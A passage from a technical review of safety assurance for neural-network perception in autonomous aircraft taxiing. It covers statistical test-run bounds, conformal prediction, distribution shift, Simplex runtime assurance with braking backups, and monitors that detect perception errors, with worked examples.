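N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives the 381 taxiing runs mentioned earlier, which took two hours to simulate. Since the aircraft had missed its 1 m target, the tool calculated the limit that would include 90% of runs, which was 1.9 m. The measured share can be off by 0.1, so the true probability of ending within 1.9 m could be as low as 80%. A second method in the toolbox needs only 126 runs and uses the largest distance among them, 2.25 m. With the same confidence, at least 90% of runs end within that distance.

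Greater precision requires many more runs because the formula divides by ε². For ε = 0.001, the number rises to 3,800,452. The toolbox used that many samples in another example, but for a tiny network that needed no flight simulator.

Engineers who only need to show that failures are rare can use a simpler calculation. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n runs succeed and this chance is below 5%, engineers can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. For small p, that takes about 3/p runs.

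| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

At the speed of the 381 simulations, three million runs would take about 1.8 years on one computer. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million, and retraining the network would mean starting the runs again. By the same calculation, the 400 runs without a failure by Julian and colleagues rule out only failure rates above about 0.75%. Aviation's numerical targets for the most severe failures are far stricter than one in a million.

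### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to bound the next one, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. Engineers sort N measured errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The next error is at or below this value with probability at least 1 − α.

For example, with 99 measured errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

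This works only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the old and new errors were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent errors from fixed conditions are exchangeable, but errors on consecutive pictures from one run generally are not. The usual remedies treat each run as one sample, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) describe in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

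The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each time step and make each one conservative enough that they all hold together. For 300 steps and an overall probability of 95%, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.05 / 300. This requires at least 5,999 recorded runs, and the bounds will be close to the largest errors in those runs.

Engineers can instead record only the largest error in each run. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95% bound, which is the largest error in any of them. However, the 95% is an average over the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded. With so few runs, there is about a 14% chance that the set they did record gives a bound that holds for fewer than 90% of future runs.

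A bound based on the largest error is also looser than necessary for most of a run, because one difficult moment sets the limit for all of it. Geng and colleagues tighten the bounds by dividing the system's states into regions, chosen by an optimisation program, and giving each region its own error bound. They then use these bounds in a reachability analysis to compute sets that contain the system at every step with the stated confidence. In tests on a simulated car that climbs a hill and a tenth-scale racing car, these sets were significantly smaller than those from bounds that vary only with time. Geng and colleagues did not test the method on taxiing, where the runway intersection at which TaxiNet performed poorly would be an obvious region.

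Calibrating on whole runs removes the need to assume that errors are uncorrelated between pictures, but future runs must still resemble the recorded ones for the bound to hold. Even a change to the steering law can invalidate the bound, because the aircraft passes through different positions and the camera takes different pictures.

### When the light changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in operation and those in the data. None of the calculations so far allow for it, and Păsăreanu and colleagues state that theirs assumes a fixed distribution of pictures and a representative, independent sample.

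Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that this assumption can hide large differences in accuracy between lighting conditions. They split the pictures that Boeing had provided into a bright set and a dark set, and built a separate confusion matrix for each. The network classified 91.25% of headings correctly in the bright set but only 53.87% in the dark set. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead in dark pictures, the network gave the correct answer for 499 pictures but estimated that the aircraft was centred and turned to one side for 621.

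They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps. They assumed that it starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and used the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Light | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
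| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One table for all pictures | 0.307 |

The combined table gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It also implies that the light can switch between bright and dark from one picture to the next. The separate tables keep the light constant for 20 steps, so they capture the correlation between errors that comes from lighting. Within those 20 steps, the model still draws the errors independently.

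Nobody knows in advance when the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also derived a rule that holds for any order of conditions. Suppose that in every condition, the probability of straying too far during one stretch is at most ε. Over k stretches, the probability is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For ε = 0.03 and ten stretches, this is 26%. ε depends on where the aircraft is likely to be when a stretch begins. The rule therefore requires a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds at the start and still holds after each stretch, whatever the light. A program called a constraint solver can check that it does. The bound is sound for the model but not tight, and ε has to be large enough for the worst lighting condition on the list.

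The rule does not cover conditions missing from the list. Someone has to anticipate rain or low sun and collect pictures for each aircraft position in those conditions. A proof with the stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues needs no probabilities, but it also covers only a stated range of conditions.

### A running estimate during the taxi

The probabilities so far describe future runs in general, but Asaadi and colleagues calculate one for the run in progress. Their assurance measure is the probability that the true CTE is below 2 m, given the current image, the network's estimates and the run so far.

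The probability comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities at one moment to those at the next. The network divides the true cross-track error into nine bands. A separate classifier made of 280 decision trees estimates from the picture how likely each band is, and the network combines this with the earlier positions and estimates. It can also forecast the probability over the next six steps of 0.33 s each. The team chose this period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit.

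In one test scene, the measure was about 95%. The team rejects the claim that the aircraft is within 2 m of the line once the probability that it is false reaches 30%. They chose this threshold with their industrial partner to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The system converts the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

Distribution shift also occurred in tests of one perception network, which was trained on pictures taken in clear weather. At 12:15 under an overcast sky, the network's estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was 2 m or more from the line. The assurance measure detected 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. At 11:45 under a clear sky, the network's estimates revealed 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond the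 limit, and the assurance measure detected 80%.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few simulated conditions, and the team had difficulty obtaining enough useful data. The 30% threshold may also be too lenient for unfamiliar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to return a uniform distribution when its inputs differ from the data used to build it. If this means equal probability for each of the nine bands, seven of which lie within the 2 m limit, the probability of being outside the limit is 2/9, or 22%. That is below the threshold, so the system would not reject the claim even though the model had no information about the aircraft's position.

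## Runtime assurance by switching to a trusted backup

In runtime assurance, engineers prove that a simple backup controller can bring the aircraft to safety from certain states, and a monitor switches from the neural network to the backup before the aircraft leaves those states. The engineers don't have to prove that the network itself is safe. If the backup works by stopping the aircraft, for example, the monitor must switch to it while the aircraft can still stop on the runway.

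### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has four parts:

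- an untrusted controller, which does the work in normal operation (here, the perception network and the steering law)
- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do no more than stop the aircraft
- a monitor, which checks at every step whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe
- a switch, which passes on the commands of one controller or the other

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a pilot flies the aircraft and the system takes over when needed to avoid hitting the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, but *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses it as an example of runtime assurance, which the paper calls the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Researchers still favour the design; for example,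 in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex layer underneath the large language and vision models used in vehicles and robots.

### Why the switch keeps the system safe

The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which engineers have proved that the backup controller keeps the system safe. It has two properties:

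1. Every state in R is safe.
2. From any state in R, one step under the backup controller leads to another state in R.

Before each step, the monitor calculates every state that the network's command could lead to. If all of them are in R, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in R at some step. If the monitor lets the network's command through, the next state is in R, because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the backup takes over, the next state is in R by property 2. An aircraft that starts in R therefore stays in R at every step, and by property 1 it is always safe.

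Nothing in this argument depends on how the network works. It could have 32 units or a billion, and it could output random numbers. The argument needs no image model either, and it still holds after someone retrains the network. It does need four premises:

- **The monitor knows the true state.** If it only knows a region that contains the true state, every state in the region has to pass the check.
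- **The motion model is valid.** It has to include everything the vehicle might do in response to a command.
- **The switch happens in time.** This includes cases where the network's software hangs or overloads the processor. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the network and the safety functions in isolated partitions of the same chip.
- **The backup is safe wherever the monitor uses it.** The brakes have to work, and stopping has to be a safe thing to do.

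R can leave out some states from which the backup would succeed. The system is still safe, but the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. If R includes states from which the backup would fail, the safety proof no longer holds. Nesti and colleagues describe calculating R by reachability analysis or by Lyapunov analysis, which looks for an energy-like quantity that always decreases under the backup. For systems too complicated for either method, they suggest a safety envelope, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance from obstacles.

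### Braking on the runway

Suppose the backup controller straightens the wheels and brakes at 2 m/s². From the usual taxi speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft stops in 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 m. If it points 30° away from the centreline, half of that distance is sideways, since sin 30° = 0.5. With the edge of the runway 10 m from the centreline, a state is recoverable if

d + (v² / 2a) sin θ ≤ 10

where d is the distance from the centreline, v the speed, a the braking rate and θ the outward heading error. While the aircraft brakes, d grows by exactly as much as the other term shrinks. The sum stays the same, so the aircraft stays in the recoverable set, as property 2 requires.

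The brakes also take time to act. If they take hold one second after the last check that the aircraft passes, the aircraft rolls another 5 m in that second and covers 11.25 m in all, 5.6 m of it sideways. The monitor therefore has to switch by the time the aircraft is 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 m from the line.

| Speed | Braking rate | Distance to stop, with delay | Sideways at 30° | Latest switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
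| 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 11.25 m | 5.6 m | 4.4 m from the line |
| 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 4.1 m | 2.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 1 m/s² (wet runway) | 17.5 m | 8.75 m | 1.25 m |

Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m is much harder to enforce this way. Even an aircraft on the centreline must move no more than 1.5 m sideways while it stops, so 11.25 sin θ ≤ 1.5, and the heading error must not exceed about 7.7°. If the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by 1 m, only 0.5 m is left, and the limit falls to 2.5°.

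These figures assume a constant heading during the one-second delay, but the network is still steering then. If it holds the wheels at 10° outwards, the nose swings out by another 10°. The aircraft then moves 6.9 m sideways, and the monitor has to switch at 3.1 m instead of 4.4 m. A designer has to limit the steering angle or allow for the largest angle the wheels can reach.

The wet runway shows that the proof depends on its motion model. A monitor designed for braking at 2 m/s² will switch at 4.4 m. If the aircraft can only brake at 1 m/s², it stops 13.1 m from the centreline, which is 3.1 m beyond the edge. The monitor could be designed for the worst braking rate, but it would then stop the aircraft far too early on a dry day.

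Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, avoid this choice by estimating the available deceleration during operation. Their vehicle is an air taxi that descends vertically, and the backup makes it stop and hover. They limit its speed to

v ≤ √((aT)² + 2aD) − aT

where T is the delay and D is the distance within which it has to stop. The same formula works for the taxiing aircraft. At a heading error of 30°, moving 1.5 m sideways takes 3 m of rolling, so D = 3 m. With a = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the highest permitted speed is 2 m/s.

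### From the model to a real robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured the effect of using too simple a motion model. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a path. Its state is its sideways offset and heading error, as in the taxiing problem, and its backup is a conventional path-following controller.

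The team divided the possible offsets and headings into cells and kept the cells from which reachability analysis proved that the robot returns to the path without straying more than 1 m from it. They repeated this for different path curvatures, so the monitor can use a larger recoverable set when the curvatures ahead are known. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup.

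To provoke failures, they reversed the main controller's turning commands. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor only had to look one control step (0.05 s) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 simulated runs, but the same rule failed badly on the real robot.

| How far the monitor looks ahead | Largest offset on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
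| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead compensates for these effects, but the team found the 15 steps by experiment, so the guarantee for the real robot depends on a limited number of tests. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and delay in the analysis, so that the safety margin comes from a proof.

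They also used the system to protect a neural network that had learned to drive from a person's example. In three runs on an urban track, with the monitor looking 12 steps ahead, the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. The largest offset was 0.41 m. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track. The monitor's calculation took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control step.

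### The ASTM F3269 pattern

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a version of this design for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Publication does not mean that regulators accept it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* calls the untrusted controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". It adds an input manager, which checks data for consistency before the monitor uses them. The monitor may check the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both.

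Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the work on the second edition, explain two of its main rules. One is that if a failure of the complex function would be critical to safety, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the strict assurance standard that the complex function cannot meet. Verification is therefore just as strict, but it applies to simpler components.

Under the other rule, the designer lists the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as its range of speeds. Each condition must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the whole system in a safe state. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

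One purpose of the standard is to let developers change the complex function without having the whole vehicle recertified. This would be a large advantage over statistical guarantees, which require restarting the test runs after every retraining.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

In 2020, Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 pattern to aircraft taxiing. Three monitors estimated the CTE independently of the network, using conventional algorithms:

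- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities that GPS measures. The system uses this estimate whenever it is the best one available.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the centreline with edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both of the others are unavailable.

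The inertial monitor comes last because its errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 2 m after 20 seconds. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after slowing or stopping.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on the aircraft's position and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain. In the braking example, halving the speed moves the latest switching point from 4.4 m to 8.0 m. Many problems could therefore resolve before a halt is necessary.

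Collins Aerospace used formal methods for the architecture around the network. A program generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both components meet their specifications. A tool called AGREE then checked the contracts between components, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For instance, a monitor might guarantee that its position estimate is correct to within 1 m, and the contingency manager might assume this and guarantee that the aircraft halts before it reaches the edge. AGREE proves that such contracts are compatible and together imply the requirement for the whole system, but it cannot prove that the GPS receiver is accurate to 1 m.

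Another tool, Resolute, produced the assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The argument splits this claim into smaller ones, for example that the monitors are diverse and the selector is correct, and links them to the architecture model.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks poorly. They trained one only on morning images and used it to taxi at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and used it to taxi at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In the noon run, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft based on its predicted CTE.

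This is a good test of the basic idea because the monitors did not depend on the network's training data. But Collins Aerospace presented individual runs as examples and reported no rate of failures or needless stops. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, a 2020 conference paper on the demonstration, likewise claims only to show how such techniques could ensure safe operation.

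Collins Aerospace also questioned whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, as the approach requires. For taxiing, the answer depends on how close the aircraft must stay to the centreline. A monitor accurate to 1 m is good enough to keep it within 10 m, but to keep it within 1.5 m, the monitor has to be about as accurate as the network should be, in which case an engineer could use the monitor to steer.

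### Correcting a command

Simplex replaces the network's command completely. Other methods change it only as far as safety requires.

A shield blocks every action that is not on a precomputed list of safe actions for the current state. In the coarse model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, where two turns in the same direction break the heading limit, a shield would forbid right turns whenever the aircraft already points right. To do this, the shield needs a correct estimate of the heading. The Boeing network classified as straight 38% of the pictures in which the aircraft pointed right, so a shield that relied on the network's estimate would often allow the dangerous turn.

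A control barrier function does the same for continuous commands such as steering angles. It is a quantity h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For the positive side of the runway, h = 10 − p, where p is the CTE. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, so h never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the network's.

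Steering needs one more step, because it changes the heading straight away but the offset only later. For the taxiing aircraft, dh/dt = −v sin θ, which does not contain the steering angle φ. The usual solution is to apply the condition twice. Let b = α(10 − p) − v sin θ, which is the margin by which the condition holds, and require db/dt ≥ −αb as well. With the motion equations from the beginning, this becomes

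αv sin θ + (v² / L) cos θ tan φ ≤ αb

Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the aircraft is 4.5 m from the line, pointing 30° outwards. Then b = 0.25, and the condition requires a steering angle of at least 14.6° back towards the line. With correct estimates, the steering law commands 16.5°, and the filter leaves this unchanged. If wrong estimates reduce the command to 5°, the filter raises it to 14.6° and the aircraft continues taxiing. The braking monitor would have stopped the aircraft in both cases, because 4.5 m is past its limit of 4.4 m.

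The filter therefore interferes less, but it has other limitations. If the wheels could turn only 12°, no command would satisfy the condition and the guarantee would no longer hold. The calculation also assumes that the steering adjusts continuously, whereas the taxiing benchmark holds each angle for one second. Jäger and colleagues add that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited controls is still an open problem. They also warn that the filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out the machinery.

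They also consider blending, in which the backup's share of the command grows gradually as the system gets closer to danger. This is smoother than a switch but harder to prove safe, because two safe commands can have an unsafe average. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other right, the average leads straight into it. Another option is to calculate the reachable set during operation instead of in advance. This makes the check less cautious, but the calculation may not finish in time.

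### Needless stops and lost performance

A monitor that intervenes too often makes the system useless, even if the system is perfectly safe. Because the monitor checks the aircraft many times a second, even rare false alarms can cause frequent stops. At 15 checks a second, one false alarm in 10,000 checks stops the aircraft needlessly about every 11 minutes.

Some stops are needless even when the monitor works as intended. In the braking example, the monitor halts an aircraft that is 4.4 m from the line and pointing 30° outwards. If the network's estimates were correct, the steering law would have turned the aircraft back about 3 m before the edge. The monitor has to stop the aircraft anyway because it does not rely on those estimates.

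One remedy is to use several backups. Jäger and colleagues combined a slower backup, which can recover from more states, with a faster one. The gain in simulation was small. The main controller could stray 0.44 m from the path on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single backups. On the real robot with a 10-step lookahead, only the combination exceeded the 1 m limit.

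Another remedy is to learn when to switch. Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, report that a learned switching rule consistently did better than one designed by hand. But a learned rule is another component that nobody can fully verify. It could safely switch earlier than a verified monitor, but not later, so it could not prevent the stops that the monitor triggers.

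*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless stops by giving the safety layer more information. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars that guards against obstacles the neural network has missed. Perception Simplex uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that provably detects every obstacle above a certain height. That height increases with distance, so the guarantee also sets a maximum safe speed. If the network misses a dangerous obstacle, Perception Simplex brings the car to a full stop. Because it has no information about where the lanes are, it also stops for harmless obstacles beside the road.

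Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The team tested this in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle. They did ten runs for each design and obstacle position.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in nearby lane | Average time for completed routes |
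|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

With either safety design, the car failed to complete any route with an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the team therefore had the safety layer send the obstacle's location to the planning software, so that the software could plan a new route before the safety layer had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%). The team did not test both kinds of communication in a single driving system.

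Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer may use such an output if it is independent of the function the layer guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The proof covers the case where obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex can be much worse than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error causes an accident with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9 if no safety layer catches it, and a lane error misleads the Synergistic Simplex safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, the probability of an accident is 0.10 with Perception Simplex, 0.51 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.91 with no safety layer.

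Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But the case may not be rare, because their test system uses a single neural network to detect both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so glare could affect both kinds of detection at once. The results also depend on working sensors and stationary obstacles, although the guarantee still applies if the obstacles are moving away from the car.

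### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft stopped on an active runway may be in the path of one that is landing. The Simplex proof does not cover this danger if the specification only concerns the distance from the centreline. If the specification also requires the aircraft to avoid other traffic, being stopped on an active runway is no longer a safe state, and the proof that the braking backup is safe no longer holds there.

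The coverage rule in ASTM F3269 requires the designer to provide another recovery function or prohibit operation at any point where halting does not keep the system safe. The simplest solution is to allow automatic taxiing only on taxiways and on runways closed to other traffic. Safety then depends on the environment assumption that air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away.

Alternatively, the backup could keep the aircraft moving, perhaps by following the centreline slowly to the next exit using GPS or conventional computer vision. Such a backup needs its own recoverable set and must meet the same level of assurance as the rest of the safety system. It is also harder to verify than a brake, and it does not help if the monitors can no longer determine the aircraft's position. The designer would still need a halt for that case, so landing traffic could still endanger a stopped aircraft,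 though this should happen less often.

ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function, but a person is usually too slow to correct steering errors. If someone takes 10 seconds to react, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and heading 30° away from the centreline travels 25 m sideways, far beyond the edge of the runway. The brakes therefore have to act first. A pilot or remote operator can then taxi the stopped aircraft off the runway, if air traffic controllers can hold off other traffic until then.

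## How a monitor can tell that the network is wrong

The switching proof assumes that the monitor has the aircraft's true position, or at least a region that contains it. But the aircraft relies on the perception network to estimate that position. If the monitor uses the same estimate and it is 5 m off, the monitor will approve commands that take the aircraft off the runway. The monitor therefore needs other evidence about whether the estimate is right.

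| Monitor | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | GPS or inertial data | difference from the network's estimate | alarm and a substitute position | the sensor drops out or is too inaccurate |
| Novelty detector | camera image | distance from the training images | novelty score | alarms at harmless oddities |
| Rules over time | recent estimates, speed, clock | temporal-logic formulas | alarm when a rule is broken | a steady error breaks no rule |
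| Network's own uncertainty | camera image | expected size of the error | error margin | confident errors on unfamiliar images |
| Geometric check | several points located in one image | mismatch with the best-fitting position | mismatch score | the errors all fit the same wrong position |
| Internal features | values inside the network | which useful features are active | score | the features are active but the estimate is wrong |
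| Learned monitor | image, or conditions such as time and weather | classifier trained on simulated failures | predicted failure | failures that the simulations lacked |

### A second source of position

The most direct check compares the network's CTE estimate with one from another sensor, as in the Collins Aerospace demonstration. Suppose GPS is accurate to 1 m and engineers accept network errors of up to 0.8 m. The two estimates can differ by up to 1.8 m even when both are within their limits, so a lower alarm threshold would cause false alarms. If the threshold is 1.8 m and no alarm sounds, the network's error is at most 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 m.

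The monitor should use the GPS position itself, which is accurate to 1 m, to decide when to brake. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether the network can stay in control. Both decisions depend on the 1 m accuracy, which someone has to establish for the receiver and the airport.

### Unusual images

A novelty detector measures how much the current image differs from the network's training images. A simple version might compare only their brightness. If the training images had an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an image with a brightness of 0.7 would be four standard deviations from the average.

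However, an unusual image is not always dangerous. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated dirt on the camera lens by placing a black square at different points in the image. The square did no harm in many places, but it was risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel, in an area the network may use to find the centreline. A monitor that reacted to every spot above a certain size would therefore raise many false alarms. Their monitor finds the spot with a conventional algorithm, weights it by the risk measured at that location, and checks that the problem persists.

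The risky places differ between networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) repeats the dirt test with two networks. The one that performed better overall was more sensitive to dirt, so the paper's system switches to the other network when dirt covers a critical spot.

An ordinary image can also be dangerous. The side marking that Chakraborty and Bansal found was well-lit runway paint, yet it led the aircraft off the runway. Which images are dangerous depends on the network. The aircraft's shadow caused Boeing's network to fail on clear afternoons, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that an evening shadow had no significant effect on theirs.

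### Rules over time

The dirt tests are part of a larger NASA project that combines two tools. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) explores the taxiing system in simulation before deployment, and R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) monitors it during operation.

SYSAI fits a statistical model to the results of simulated runs, then chooses the next run near the model's estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This saves time, because each run down the runway takes about three minutes. One analysis by He and colleagues allowed the aircraft to stray up to 40 feet (12 m) from the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and later ones contained the aircraft's shadow.

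The team turned such findings into rules that R2U2 checks during taxiing:

- The aircraft must not be far to the right of the line and pointing further right for more than, say, 10 seconds.
- The network's estimates must not jump suddenly or stay constant for long.
- The aircraft must not weave from side to side.
- The system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.
- The switch must not alternate too often between two controllers.

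Many of the rules tolerate brief violations, because the steering usually corrects them. For example, one rule raises an alarm if

H[0,2] (|HE| > 10°)

where H[0,2] means "at every moment in the past 2 seconds". The time limit has to suit the distance requirement. At 5 m/s and a heading error of 10°, the aircraft moves 1.7 m sideways in 2 seconds, which is already more than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. In 10 seconds it moves 8.7 m. The operating hours are also generous, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 pm.

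Another weakness is that most of the position rules use the network's own estimates of CTE and HE. If a camera freezes, the estimates stop changing and R2U2 can detect the fault. But if every CTE estimate is 1 m too high, the estimates still change smoothly and look plausible, so they break none of these rules. The system also receives GPS data, but He and Schumann treat these as unverified. They do not report how often the complete monitor detects a fault or raises a false alarm.

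### The network's own uncertainty

A network can learn to output an error margin with each estimate. During training, it receives a penalty that depends on the actual error e and the standard deviation σ that it predicted:

penalty = e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 for a predicted uncertainty of σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4. The penalty is lowest when the predicted uncertainty matches the error, so training discourages both overestimates and underestimates.

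*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an aircraft approaching a runway. Neural networks locate the four corners of the runway in the image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The team trained the networks on 10,093 images and validated them on 1,261. The network they chose for the uncertainty tests was wrong by 0.8 pixels on average and typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel. Its predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20%.

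These error margins are reliable only for images like those in the data. On unfamiliar images, the network may be badly wrong and still predict a small error. A second check therefore compares the four corners with the known shape of the runway.

### Integrity checks from satellite navigation

The second check comes from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method for finding faulty satellite signals. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the error of its clock. If it receives a fifth, it can test whether all five measurements fit a single position.

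The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation make up six unknowns, so two numbers are left over for checking. The monitor works as follows:

1. It finds the position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
3. It divides each remaining mismatch by its predicted standard deviation, then squares and adds the results to get a total T.
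4. It raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold.

If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, T has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold t is

P(T > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 13.8 for T therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. On the validation images, T closely followed the predicted distribution. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a fault by moving the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position, and T clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

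That error is large and affects only two of the corners. If all four shift by the same amount, they may fit a slightly different aircraft position almost perfectly, and the monitor then raises no alarm. The team acknowledges that the method gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones.

The check does not work for TaxiNet as it stands. TaxiNet estimates two numbers, the cross-track error (CTE) and the heading error (HE), and the aircraft's situation also has two unknowns, so there is no extra estimate to check for consistency. For the check to work, a taxiing network would have to locate extra points, such as runway lights or the edges of markings.

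### Features inside the network

A monitor can also examine the values inside the network, as the guard of Păsăreanu and colleagues does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to make such values understandable to a person. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its output.

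Their network divides a landing image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so the team looked for recurring patterns across the numbers. They found 512 patterns, and a weighted sum of eight of them describes a patch well. Some patterns are active on runway edges or threshold markings, and others on the textures of a particular simulator.

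To separate useful patterns from incidental ones, the researchers used images from four sources: a flight simulator and three collections based on satellite or aerial pictures. A pattern active about equally often in all four counts as "content", and one concentrated in some of them counts as "style". The dividing line is the median, so half the patterns are content by definition. Content patterns accounted for 82% of the total weight in the network's output.

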